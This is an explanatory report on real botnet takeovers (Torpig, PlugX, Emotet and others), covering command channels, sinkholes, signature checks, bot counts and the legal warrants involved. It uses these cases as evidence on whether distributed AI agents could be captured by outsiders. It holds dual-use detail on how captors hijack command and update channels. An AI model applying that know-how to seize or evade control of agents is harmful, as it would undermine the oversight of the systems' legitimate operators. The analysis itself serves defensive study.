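# Botnet takeovers as evidence on whether distributed software agents can be captured

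## How a botnet is controlled and what it means to capture one

A botnet is a large set of computers that are infected with malicious software and take orders from one operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords, knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and sell access to gangs that encrypt victims' files for ransom. Researchers and police have several times taken a botnet away from its operator and left the infected machines running. These takeovers are also relevant to AI agents, because an agent might one day be similarly distributed, running as many copies on many computers.

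In this report, a bot is an infected computer together with the malware that receives commands on it. *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* (Kemmerer, 2013) uses the word for the program alone, while a US Department of Justice (2023) warrant application about the Qakbot botnet uses it for the computer. The difference matters only when someone deletes the program but keeps the computer. The operator is the person or group that controls the botnet, and a command server is a machine from which the bots get commands and updates.

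### One bot, one cycle

Torpig, a botnet that stole banking data, is a useful example because a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took it over in January 2009 and observed it from the inside. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) describes how a computer becomes infected. The victim opens an ordinary web page that the attackers have altered. Hidden code in the page attacks the browser and, if it finds a vulnerability, makes the computer download a program called Mebroot. Mebroot does no harm by itself, but it can install other software. It contacts its command server, which sends it the Torpig modules to install.

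From then on, Mebroot reports its modules and their versions to a server every two hours and collects any updates. Every 20 minutes, Torpig contacts a different server and uploads the data it has stolen. That server can reply with an acknowledgement or a configuration file, which sets how often the bot should make contact, lists backup servers and gives the details of the next fraud. When the computer's owner visits the login page of a bank listed in the file, Torpig fetches a forged form and shows it inside the real page.

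Other botnets check in at different intervals (Qakbot's bots contacted their server every one to four minutes), but the order of events is much the same: the bot finds the server, reports, receives an order or an update, and executes it. In most botnets the bot initiates contact, so the operator does not have to keep track of machines that change address or go offline at night. This also makes the bot dependent on whoever answers. Capturing a botnet mostly means answering the bots in the operator's place, in a form that they accept.

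### Where bots look for orders

The simplest design gives each bot a fixed list of server addresses. Defenders can block a fixed address, so operators put tiers of relay servers in front of the one that controls the botnet. In the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an FBI agent described this arrangement in Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware. Each bot carried a list of dozens of Tier 1 servers and tried them in turn about every fifteen minutes. Most were web servers that had been hacked, apparently without their owners' knowledge. Tier 1 passed the traffic to Tier 2, which passed it to Tier 3, where the control panel was. Qakbot also had three tiers, but its Tier 1 relays were bots with an extra module, and each bot's list held only 10 to 20 of them.

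Taking one relay offline does little to help a defender, because the bot moves on to the next address. The weak point is higher up, at the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers. Someone who controls one of these can put their own file where the bots look for the next update, and that file can contain a new address list and new encryption keys. Qakbot could also be captured through its relays, because an outsider with the right keys could order them to forward traffic elsewhere.

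A second design replaces the fixed list with a domain generation algorithm. Every bot computes the domain names at which to look for its command server, often from the current date, and tries them until one gives a valid answer. The operator has to register only one of the names. Gameover Zeus, a botnet behind more than $100 million in thefts, could generate 1,000 names a week as a fallback, according to Krebs on Security (2014). But the malware contains the algorithm, so anyone who takes it apart can compute the names in advance and try to capture the botnet by registering them first. The Santa Barbara team captured Torpig by buying names that its operators had not yet registered.

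Capturing a botnet this way is easier than silencing it. According to slides on Torpig from UC Santa Barbara, a defender must register every domain name, because the operator can regain the bots with just one. Where all bots try the names in the same order, though, a captor needs only the first few.

In a peer-to-peer botnet the bots pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each bot keeps a peer list, a short list of other bots that it contacts at intervals. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, argued that this design is weak because the network stops working unless bots cooperate, yet bots cannot check who the others are. A secure check would need the kind of central authority that the design is meant to avoid. An outsider can therefore join as a peer and capture the network by feeding the other bots false peer lists.

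Real botnets mix these designs, which is why many takeover attempts fail. Gameover Zeus used peers for routine communication, promoted some bots to relays, and kept generated domain names as a backup. One of the people who hijacked it told Krebs on Security that attacking the peers is pointless if the operator can still use the generated names. The same team had failed earlier because it did not know about the relays, through which the bots could still reach the operator.

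### Sinkholes, signatures and head counts

To create a sinkhole, someone other than the botnet's operator sets up a server and redirects the bots to it. The server may only log incoming connections. In a peer-to-peer botnet, it often also has to imitate a real peer, because bots drop neighbours that stop responding. Rossow and colleagues specified that sinkholing such a botnet succeeds exactly when every live bot's peer list contains at least one sinkhole and no other bot it can reach. The decentralised network has then become a centralised one, with the captor at the centre.

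Someone who can steer bots may still be unable to command them if the bots use command authentication, a cryptographic check that an order comes from the holder of the right key. Plain encryption does not provide this check, because the bot needs the decryption key to read its own traffic and an analyst can extract that key from the malware. With digital signatures, the operator signs each order with a private key that he never shares, and the bots carry only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Of the twelve peer-to-peer variants that Rossow and colleagues compared, three (Storm, Waledac and Miner) had no signatures, and all those still active in November 2012 had them. Some bots will obey an old signed order that a stranger replays, but signatures are the main reason a person can hold a whole botnet in a sinkhole and be unable to give it new orders.

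*Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (Monrose, 2007) distinguishes two senses of a botnet's size: its footprint, which is all the machines infected over a period, and its live population, which is the machines in contact with the command channel at one time. The footprint measures how far the infection has spread, but only the live population indicates how much an order issued now can accomplish, whoever issues it.

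Stone-Gross and colleagues counted 182,914 Torpig bots over ten days, but the median live population was 49,272, or about 27 percent of the footprint. Counting internet addresses would have given a much higher total, since 1,247,642 of them contacted the team's server in that period. Home connections change address often, and one machine did so 694 times. The team could correct for this because Torpig's bots sent a nearly unique identifier. Many botnets provide no such identifier, and Dittrich (2012), in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, found published estimates for the same botnet that differed by two or three orders of magnitude. People who take over botnets also have an obvious incentive to claim victory over the world's biggest. A captor who keeps control for several days can reach more bots than the live population suggests, because machines that are off at first may connect later.

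### Four outcomes under one name

Officials and reporters tend to call all of these operations takedowns. Perdisci, Dagon and Lee (2013) used "taking down" for the disruption of command servers, which is fairly precise. A US attorney used the same verb in the US Department of Justice's announcement about Emotet, although police in that operation had also sent the bots a new file. The Gameover team objected to the word, and one member told Krebs on Security, "It's not a takedown. It's a takeover." At least four different things can happen in these operations, with different implications for whether anyone has seized anything.

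In the mildest case, someone switches off the command servers. In August 2010 the security company Last Line of Defense asked internet providers to disconnect the command servers of Pushdo, a spam botnet, and reached the providers that hosted about two-thirds of them. According to Dittrich, spam fell for roughly 48 hours, then backup servers took over and the botnet regained its full strength. Even a complete shutdown leaves the malware on every machine, still trying to contact a command server. The operator loses control of the bots, perhaps permanently, but nobody else gains it.

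Someone can also redirect the bots and watch them. This happened to Torpig, and the US Department of Justice (2018) asked a court to allow it for Joanap, malware that North Korean operators used. The FBI wanted the infected computers to connect to machines under its control. Sometimes the people watching could do more but choose not to. The Santa Barbara team considered ordering Torpig's bots to uninstall the malware but decided against it because nobody could predict what that would do to the victims' computers.

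Giving the bots orders goes a step further, and the clearest early cases come from the police. In October 2010 the Dutch police seized 143 servers of Bredolab, a network that installed other malware, and used them to send the bots a small program that opened a window telling the owner about the infection. Dittrich reported that as many as 100,000 people followed the link in the window and as few as 55 complained formally. Slides in OWASP's *Neutralizing Peer-to-Peer Botnets, Deliberately Destroying Drones* (2013) say the police could send the program because Bredolab did not sign its commands. In 2011 a US court let the FBI send the order "stop" to the bots of another botnet, Coreflood, but allowed the order "remove" only if the computer's owner had agreed in writing. Both orders would have travelled over the same channel, so the restriction was legal rather than technical.

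Finally, someone may remove the malware. When a captor does this through the botnet's own channel, removal is the last command the bots carry out, and it ends the captor's control as well as the operator's. Removing the bot software does not necessarily remove other malware from the computer. The file that police sent to Emotet's bots cut them off from the operators but left in place any ransomware or password stealer that Emotet had already installed, and the FBI described the same limits for its planned "Qakbot Uninstaller".

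Which of these four outcomes is best depends on the purpose. The owner of an infected computer wants the bot removed. For testing whether a distributed agent can change hands, successfully commanding the bots is the strongest evidence, directing them to a sinkhole when they won't accept an outsider's commands is partial evidence, and switching off a server is hardly evidence at all.

### Taking the agent or taking its machine

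Capture means gaining the power to redirect or command bots that are still running. The captor works through the bots' own control channel, and the bots stay on their machines with their access and whatever they have collected. Eviction means removing someone else's malware from a machine and taking control of the machine. Criminals do this to one another to install their own malware.

Capture and eviction exploit different weaknesses. Capture exploits the way an agent decides whom to obey, and because all copies decide in the same way, a single success can spread to every copy. Eviction depends on weak security in each host, so the newcomer has to break into the machines one by one, even if a script does it. Police who remove malware and leave the computer to its owner are doing neither. Some operations combine the two. The FBI planned to use Qakbot's built-in commands to replace one module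 of the malware on the Tier 1 relays with an FBI module, which would capture the agent and also replace part of it.

Spreading an agent over many machines protects it against destruction, since losing a single bot has little effect on the operator, according to the UC Santa Barbara slides. But it arguably makes the agent easier to seize. Thousands of bots form one botnet only because they share an address list, a naming rule or a trusted key, and whoever gets hold of what they share may get them all. On the other hand, an operator can keep the signing key offline, provide several independent channels, and use whichever one survives to push out an update. Torpig's operators still had such a channel in Mebroot, and after ten days they used it to send the bots a new naming rule, which ended the researchers' control.

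The evidence on botnet takeovers varies in quality. Takeovers by researchers come with the best measurements, because the bots reported directly to the researchers, but the researchers chose botnets in which they had already found a flaw. Court applications describe methods step by step and under oath, but law enforcement agents write them before the operation. The Qakbot application of August 2023 is therefore evidence of what the FBI intended, and only later counts of bots can show how much of it worked. Contested takeovers are the best test of how long a captor can keep control of a botnet when its operator still has a key or a spare channel. Malware that deletes its rivals demonstrates eviction but is weak evidence about capture. Models and laboratory botnets let a researcher change one feature of a design at a time, which no live operation allows, but they usually leave out a human operator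 who fights back.

Publication also skews the sample, probably towards success, because failures are seldom announced. Still, only four of the nine highly publicised operations up to 2011 that Dittrich tabulated succeeded at the first attempt. Experiments on AI agents bear most directly on the comparison, because an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language may have no equivalent of the signature check that stopped so many captors from giving orders.

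## Researchers who took over live botnets

Torpig's bots had no signature check, and the Santa Barbara team took them over in January 2009 with a few domain names and a web server. Ten days later the operators regained control through a second channel that the team did not control. In 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over PlugX, a spying program, just as cheaply. Its operators had already abandoned the command server, and nobody took control back from Sekoia and the French police in more than a year. Both designs let outsiders take control, so the outcomes probably differed because Torpig's operators were still active and had another way to reach the machines.

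### Buying Torpig's next names

Torpig's bots computed the domain names of their command server from the date. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes the order in which the bots tried them. A bot first computed a name that changed every week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of these led to a working command server, it computed a second name, which changed every day, and tried the same three endings. If those also failed, it used a few fixed names from its configuration file. All bots tried the same names in the same order.

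To keep control under this scheme, the operators had to own at least one name on the list and make sure nobody else owned an earlier one. They usually registered the weekly .com name, and sometimes the .net name as a backup, but seldom far in advance. The team therefore registered the .com and .net names for the three weeks from 25 January to 15 February 2009. The operators already held the .biz names, but a bot would try those only if the .com and .net names failed.

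The takeover cost very little. *Researchers Seize Botnet, Peer Into Net's Dark Side*, an InternetNews interview with the team, reported a cost of about $20 for two domain names. Three weekly names with two endings each would make six domains, but at the time each cost $5 to $10 a year, so all six would have cost at most $60, plus hosting.

The team expected complaints because its server would look like a criminal's to outsiders. It rented space from two hosting companies known for ignoring complaints and bought the domain names from two registrars. At the end of January, one registrar suspended the .com name after a bank complained. The bots moved to the .net name, which the team also owned, and kept sending data.

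Torpig's bots accepted any server that replied in the right format. Nothing in the reply proved who had sent it, so the bots could not distinguish the team's server from the operators'. Torpig scrambled its traffic, but researchers had broken the scheme in late 2008, and each bot sent the key openly along with its data. Researchers had earlier redirected the bots of Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself), but they could not send replies that those bots would accept, because Conficker authenticated its commands.

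### Ten days in the operators' place

Infected machines contacted the team's server on their own, so the team did not have to search for them. The first 359 did so on 19 January, six days before the switch to the team's first weekly domain name, probably because their clocks were wrong. The others followed from 25 January, and more than three-quarters of the bots that the team saw in ten days appeared within the first 48 hours.

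The bots kept stealing data but now sent it to the team, which collected almost 70 GB. The data included 1,660 payment card numbers and the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated from underground prices that ten days of this data could have earned the operators between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The team passed information to banks, internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense.

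The botnet also kept growing. The technical-report version of *Your Botnet is My Botnet* reports 49,294 new infections during the takeover, more than a quarter of all the bots the team counted. New machines could still be infected because the team had captured only the server that collected the stolen data. The operators still had the altered web pages that infected visitors and Mebroot, the program that installed Torpig on each machine. The bots also carried twelve different build labels, which the team took to mark separate customers who paid for a share of the data. If that is right, capturing the one server cut off every customer at once.

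The team answered every bot with a simple acknowledgement, because bots that got no valid reply would have moved on to the criminals' .biz domains. It could also have sent a configuration file. An empty one might have removed Torpig's list of target banks, and an altered one could have pointed the bots to a different source of forged bank forms. The team sent neither, because it could not predict the effect on critical machines such as a hospital server. For the same reason, it decided against an uninstall order, following its rule that the experiment should leave no user worse off.

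Torpig is weaker evidence of capture than it might have been, because the researchers chose not to send the bots a configuration file. Bots on more than 180,000 machines accepted the researchers' server as their command server, and the team knew how to write a configuration file, so the bots would very likely have followed one.

A lawyer told the team that collecting the data might not count as a wiretap, since the infected machines were sending it to the team's server and the team was not intercepting it on its way to someone else. That argument covers receiving data from a bot but doesn't obviously cover sending it commands, a problem Sekoia ran into fourteen years later.

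### Why addresses are a poor count of bots

Torpig computed each bot's identifier from the machine's hard disk, so the team could count machines as well as the 1,247,642 addresses that contacted its server. It found 180,835 distinct identifiers. It added 2,079 for cases where machines with the same identifier reported a different operating system, language setting or version of Torpig, which brought the count to 182,914. It then subtracted 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers and people probing the server, leaving 182,800 bots, or 6.8 addresses for each bot.

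The main cause is that home connections change address, and providers differ a great deal in how often this happens, as the technical report's figures by country show:

| Country | Addresses | Bots | Addresses per bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

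Germany had fewer than half as many infections as the United States, but counting addresses would suggest it had twice as many. Dividing the address counts by a standard factor would not fix this, because the correct factor for Germany is more than four times that for the United States.

The error also grows with time. New addresses kept appearing at an average of 4,690 an hour for the whole ten days, while the number of new bots fell quickly after the initial surge. Within a single hour, there were only 1.3 percent fewer bots than addresses, because a bot that reports every 20 minutes rarely changes address between reports. Over a day, the difference was 36.5 percent. Over ten days, the address count was nearly seven times too high, and it would have kept rising. An hourly count of addresses is therefore a good estimate of the live population (a median of 49,272 for Torpig), but a count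 over several months is of little use for estimating the number of machines.

Shared connections cause the opposite error, an undercount. Computers in an office or household often share one public address, and 78.9 percent of Torpig's bots were behind connections like this. In one group the team could examine, 9,336 bots used only 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of them. Across Torpig as a whole, changing addresses distorted the count much more than shared ones did, but the reverse could be true of a botnet made up mostly of office computers.

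### How the operators got Torpig back

Mebroot had its own command servers and its own encryption, which no publicly available tool could get around. It also used generated domain names, so in principle it had the same weakness as Torpig, but the operators closely controlled those names. On 4 February, they used Mebroot's regular update check to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different naming algorithm. Once a machine installed the update, its bot stopped looking for the team's names, so the team lost control of the botnet even though it held the names for another eleven days.

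The team could not have prevented this by controlling the server that Torpig reported to, because the operators still controlled which version of Torpig was on the machines. A configuration file might have steered the bots to other servers for a while, but the next update through Mebroot could have undone that too. To capture the machines permanently, the team would have needed to control Mebroot as well, or to cut it off from its servers. The team never learned why the operators waited ten days to use Mebroot, which had been available to them from the start.

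According to the InternetNews interview, one input to the new algorithm was the first letter of the most common subject on Twitter. Unlike a date, that letter can't be predicted a month ahead, so a captor could no longer buy a single name in advance and wait. Two team members worked out the new algorithm, but the interview left open whether they could repeat the takeover. If the letter was the only unpredictable part, a captor could still have bought a name for every letter of the alphabet, at a correspondingly higher price.

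The takeover had no lasting effect on the botnet's size. In November 2009, Stone-Gross and colleagues found roughly 50,000 infected machines online at the same time, with a peak of 80,000, close to the live population they had seen in January and February. They counted IP addresses by the hour, the only interval over which such counts had proved reliable.

Several months after the experiment, the operators also replaced Torpig's weak scrambling with the stronger encryption that Mebroot used. This made it harder to imitate a command server and to read the stolen data. The team could not establish whether the change was a reaction to the takeover or an ordinary update, which was possible because Mebroot had already been using the same encryption. The team had worried about provoking such changes, and told InternetNews that this was one reason it did not try to disable the botnet.

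### The cost of registering every name

Torpig's operators could have prevented the takeover by registering their domain names earlier, or by generating more names than anyone could afford to buy, as Conficker's developers had already done. Newer versions of Conficker generated 50,000 names a day, or 18.25 million a year. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering all of them, at $5 to $10 each, would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

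The operator pays far less, perhaps $10 each time he wants to reach his bots, because he needs only one name that they will try. If he changes the program to generate ten times as many names, his cost barely changes, but the captor must pay ten times as much to buy the whole list. The captor wastes most of what he pays, because he buys each name for a year and the bots may look for it on only one day. Conficker's algorithm also included some randomness, so a captor could not rely on all its bots trying the same few names first, as Torpig's did.

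The calculation assumes that the captor buys the names at retail price. Registrars, however, can refuse to sell a name or suspend one they have sold. Stone-Gross and colleagues therefore called for closer cooperation between registrars and security researchers, although they thought that most registrars lacked the resources, the incentives or the culture for it. The long list of names is too expensive for a university team to buy, but it might not stop an organised effort that has the registrars' help.

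The operator can't afford to buy every domain name on a long list either, so anyone can buy a few and be contacted by some of his bots. Conficker's operators could accept this because the bots checked where their commands came from. Without that check, a longer list would make it harder to take over the whole botnet but easier for outsiders to take over part of it.

### PlugX, a botnet without an operator

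PlugX lets its user control someone else's computer remotely. Groups linked to the Chinese state have used versions of it since at least 2008, and in 2020 one of them, Mustang Panda, turned it into a worm that spreads on USB drives. The worm copies itself to any drive plugged into an infected computer. When someone opens the drive on another computer and clicks on what looks like the usual folder, the worm shows the expected files and installs itself in the background. Its developers apparently wanted to reach networks without an internet connection, but it also spread well beyond any plausible list of targets. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, published by the security company Sophos in March 2023, describes outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

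Unlike Torpig, which could search for a command server, this version of PlugX relied on a single internet address written into the program. In September 2023 nothing was answering at that address, and Sekoia acquired it for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) reported in *Unplugging PlugX* that their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

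The bots would also have run commands from Sekoia. PlugX encrypted its traffic, but any analyst could find one part of the key in the malware, and whoever ran the server could choose the other. PlugX did not use public-key cryptography to verify that commands came from its real operator.

Aimé and Meslay pointed out that anyone who held the address could still send commands to such a botnet, even though people might regard it as dead because its operators had lost control of it. Anyone able to intercept traffic to the address could do the same. Another criminal could have bought access to the infected machines for about $7, without infecting any of them. The researchers added that the same method had worked in cases other than PlugX.

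The PlugX takeover is perhaps the more worrying of the two for distributed agents in general. Torpig's operators lost their bots because they were careless about registering domain names, and recovered them because they were still paying attention. PlugX's operators were gone, so nobody contested the takeover. If copies of a program keep checking for instructions after their operator has gone, the next person to respond can take control of them for as long as the machines keep running.

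It's less clear how many machines Sekoia had captured. Its server received connections from 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day, and from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries in six months. Sekoia later said the worm had affected "several million victims worldwide" (The Hacker News, *PlugX Malware*, 2024). The six-month total may be far too high, since Torpig's address count was almost seven times too high after only ten days. Address counts also miss some machines, because offices share connections and machines that never went online could not contact the server. The daily figure is the better guide and implies roughly 100,000 machines, though the true number could be much higher or lower. Based on that figure, Aimé and Meslay called the PlugX network "essentially a small botnet".

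### Removing PlugX, country by country

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to clean the machines. The first used PlugX's own self-delete command, which the server could trigger with a single reply that was the same for every infected computer. But this left the worm on any USB drive, which could then infect the computer again. The second method sent the computer a small program that removed the worm from both the machine and any infected drive plugged into it. The program then moved the user's hidden files back where they belonged. This method took six replies and was much more intrusive, because it meant running new code on a stranger's computer and changing the files on the drive.

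Neither method could reach an offline computer or an unplugged drive. The researchers concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable". Someone who captures a worm's command server controls the copies that connect to it, but the other copies can keep spreading without orders.

Sekoia could have sent the removal command to every bot that contacted its server. It did not, because changing computers around the world without their owners' consent raised legal problems, and it left the decision to the authorities in each country. Under its plan, a government would supply a list of networks in its territory. For three months, the server would answer every PlugX request from those networks, but no others, with a removal command or program.

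French prosecutors opened the campaign on 18 July 2024, with Europol's support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that Sekoia took one week to build a website where each country could choose which networks to clean. Thirty-four countries asked for records of infected addresses on their territory, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware remotely, and ten did so. Most removals used PlugX's own deletion command, the less intrusive method.

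In all, the server sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses, far fewer than the 90,000 or more addresses that had been reporting every day. Sekoia wrote in a December 2024 report, quoted by The Hacker News, that this was not surprising, because the participating countries were not the most heavily infected ones and some had listed only a few networks. The server sent an average of nearly eleven payloads to each address. Several infected computers may have shared an address, or infected drives may have reinfected machines that had just been cleaned, but the published totals don't separate these possibilities.

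The United States used the same server under a series of court warrants, the first issued on 28 August 2024. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant*, which an FBI agent wrote that December, describes the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the server, which French police could now operate, the server requested the computer's internet address and, if the address was in the United States, sent the deletion command. The FBI had already tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. The lack of such a test had held back the Santa Barbara team. The agent also asked the court to seal the application until it ordered otherwise, and to let the FBI wait until 11 January 2025 before notifying the computers' owners, because publicity might give the hackers a chance to alter the malware.

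The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Later that month the Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and 4,258 is about nine percent of that number. The FBI probably cleaned a larger share of the infected machines, though how much larger is unknown, because the addresses had accumulated over some fifteen months and many must have belonged to machines that had already contacted the server from another address.

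According to the affidavit, the FBI arrived at the figure of 4,258 by counting devices that had contacted the server and been sent the deletion command. A bot that has deleted itself can't send confirmation, so the count doesn't show how many deletions succeeded. The phrase "computers and networks" also suggests that some entries in the count stood for more than one machine. The agent also wrote in the affidavit that numerous infected computers remained in the United States in mid-December, after the server had spent almost four months sending the deletion command to American bots whenever they contacted it.

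## The Emotet takeover of 2021

In January 2021 police took over Emotet while its operators were still running it, and they controlled the bots for 89 days. The police had got into the operators' own servers, so they did not need a domain name or an abandoned address, as the researchers who captured Torpig and PlugX had. They put a file where the bots looked for their next update, and the bots installed it. In April the same file disabled Emotet on the machines. By November the operators were building a new botnet, but they had to start from fresh infections.

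### Getting into the servers

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole bank details. Its operators infected computers through email attachments and links, and later charged other gangs to install their own malware on the infected machines. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI's investigation began with a school system in North Carolina, whose network Emotet disabled for about two weeks in 2017 at a cost of more than $1.4 million.

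Emotet's bots checked in about every fifteen minutes through three tiers of servers. An FBI agent explained in the US Department of Justice warrant application of 22 February 2021 that the operators rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers, while most of the Tier 1 relays belonged to other people. Finding the rented servers mattered most because anyone who controlled them could reach the bots through all the relays at once.

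The German part of the search started with logs carelessly left open to anyone on a server in Brazil that was distributing malware connected with Emotet. The Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram described the server in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022). The logs pointed to a machine in Germany, which prosecutors put under surveillance, but it produced no useful leads. Federal police got better ones by analysing the malware itself, and many more servers were then put under surveillance.

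Dutch police had been investigating Emotet since July 2019. In a statement that the website Privacy-Web republished, they said that two of Emotet's three main servers were in the Netherlands and that they had used their legal hacking powers to get in. On some servers they found backups that the operators could have used to resume operations fairly quickly after a shutdown, so the police needed to change the bots as well as switch off the servers.

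### What the bots downloaded

On 26 January 2021, police in several countries acted together against Emotet. A police force outside the United States replaced the Emotet update on servers in its own territory with a file it had written. When bots next contacted these servers, they downloaded and installed the file as an ordinary update. The FBI agent did not name the country, but the Dutch statement said that police had placed the update on the Dutch servers, and Germany's federal police, the BKA, led the later removal.

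The file replaced the list of Tier 1 relays with a list of police servers, so the bots contacted the police instead of the operators' relays, which showed the police where the bots were. It also changed the encryption keys, so any operators who still managed to reach a bot would not have a key that it accepted.

The police servers were a sinkhole. They recorded each bot's address and routing information so that someone could warn the owner, but they did not forward its traffic or collect the contents of the computer. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, found that the part that contacted the police was very similar to the normal Emotet program. The captured machines were still running a version of Emotet, but with different settings and under police control.

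Police had to rely on the criminals' relays to deliver the file. The maintainer of a public list of botnet servers told Krebs on Security (2021) that 98 Emotet control servers had been active before 25 January and that the list now showed 20. He couldn't tell whether police had commandeered any of the 20. In a comment under the article, Krebs pointed out that the operation could not continue if all the control servers went offline. Anyone using this method has to leave part of the old network running until the bots have received the file through it.

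Machines that Emotet infected after the takeover also came under police control, because the channels that had distributed the original malware now delivered the police file. Hasherezade and Segura showed a computer that was infected through a malicious document, then downloaded the police file and reported to a police server. Unlike the researchers who took over Torpig, the police had captured the botnet's update channel.

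The Emotet takeover is strong evidence that an outsider can capture a botnet, because the bots accepted new code and new controllers from someone other than their operator. It is weaker evidence that the bots were easy to deceive, because the file came from the operators' own servers through the usual procedure, and little distinguished it from a genuine update. Even signed updates might not have prevented the takeover if the operators kept the signing key on one of the servers the police had entered. Emotet was vulnerable because a few rented servers could change every bot, and those servers were in countries whose police were willing to cooperate.

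Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called the operation "a unique and new approach". That was an exaggeration, because police had already sent a warning window to Bredolab's bots and a stop command to Coreflood's. The Emotet operation went further by sending bots worldwide a replacement for the malware itself.

### How many bots the file reached

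The servers gave police the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that had contacted Emotet's infrastructure since April 2020. Published figures for the takeover are much smaller, and they count different things:

| Computers | Where | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.6 million | Worldwide | Appeared infected at some time from 1 April 2020 to 22 January 2021 |
| Over 45,000 | United States | The American part of the same list |
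| More than 50,000 | Worldwide | Redirected to police servers, as announced on 16 April 2021 |
| About 2,000 | United States | Received the police file from 26 January to 19 February 2021 |

The file seems to have reached only 4.4 percent of American bots (2,000 of 45,000) and about 3 percent of bots worldwide. Neither ratio is a reliable measure of the takeover's success rate, though either would be a poor result if it were.

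The main problem is the larger number, the 45,000 American computers. The FBI agent called them "currently-infected", but they came from a list that covered almost ten months, and many owners must have cleaned or replaced their machines in that time. The police also seem to have identified computers by internet address, so a machine whose address changed would have appeared more than once. Torpig's American bots used 2.9 addresses each in only ten days. If the same factor applied to Emotet, the 45,000 addresses would represent about 15,500 machines, and the file would have reached 13 percent of them. This is only an illustration, since a ten-month list probably contains more duplicates than a ten-day one, while offices whose computers share an address cause the opposite error.

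The smaller number has its own limit, because a computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. A machine in normal use would have had hundreds of chances to do so over the 24 days to 19 February, since a bot that tries every fifteen minutes makes about 32 attempts in an eight-hour day. Most of the 43,000 computers that had not received the file were therefore probably clean, out of use or duplicates. Some may still have been infected but had relay lists so out of date that no address on them led to the police. The FBI evidently thought enough infected machines remained to justify another two weeks.

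The police probably captured far more than 4 percent of the bots still active, but the published figures don't show how much more. Calculating the share would require knowing how many individual machines were active Emotet bots on 26 January.

Some reports instead overstated how many computers police captured. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) put the number of computers removing Emotet in April at roughly one million. The day after the takeover began, the Dutch statement had claimed that the infection was no longer active on the computers of more than a million victims. Both figures are close to the size of the whole botnet. The German count of 50,000, about one-twentieth as large, covers machines that police had redirected, so it is a better guide to how many they captured.

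### The removal on 25 April

The police file repeatedly checked the computer's clock and removed Emotet once 25 April 2021 had arrived. The researcher who first reported the date misread it as 25 March because the program numbered the months from zero. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* gave the removal time as 1 p.m. by each computer's clock.

A computer that was off or disconnected on 25 April would remove Emotet the next time it ran, without a further order from the police and even if their servers had disappeared. PlugX, by contrast, deleted itself only when a bot contacted Sekoia's server and got the command in reply. Storing the order on the machine in advance makes removal more reliable, but the captor must get the code right the first time.

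When SearchSecurity asked the BKA why the police waited three months to remove Emotet, a spokesperson pointed to the agency's January statement. The statement said that Emotet was no longer dangerous once the bots reported to the police, but that investigators still needed to identify the infected systems, secure evidence and let the owners clean up completely. Hasherezade and Segura suggested that administrators may have needed time for forensic analysis and for finding other infections. The two explanations are compatible, because an Emotet infection was often a sign that something worse was on the same network. Bertram described how the police passed the addresses of infected systems to national computer emergency teams, which passed them to internet providers, who could warn their customers. Immediate removal would have ended the bots' contact with the police, which made those warnings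 possible.

The removal routine deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet automatically, then ended the running program. It was also supposed to move the police file to a temporary folder, but Hasherezade and Segura found that one wrong value made it first create an empty file under the name it was about to use. Because the name was already taken, the move failed and the police file stayed where it was. This did no harm, since nothing on the computer would start the file again.

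Emotet's original program file also stayed on the disk, in what Bertram called quarantine. On 16 April the BKA had published a search pattern to help administrators find what remained. Other gangs' malware was a more serious problem. An analyst quoted by the security company Duo warned that IcedID, QakBot and TrickBot, three programs that criminals used to steal data or prepare further attacks, would survive the removal. Criminals could therefore still use TrickBot to get into an infected computer after the police had removed Emotet from it.

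### Warrants for thousands of unknown computers

A US magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district, but a botnet's bots might be anywhere. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, an exception that took effect in 2016, lets a single judge authorise remote searches of computers in many districts. The investigation must concern offences of computer damage, and the computers must have been damaged without authorisation and be in five or more districts. The FBI agent listed eight districts where infected machines appeared to be. Damage was easy to show because the law defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and Emotet had impaired all of these.

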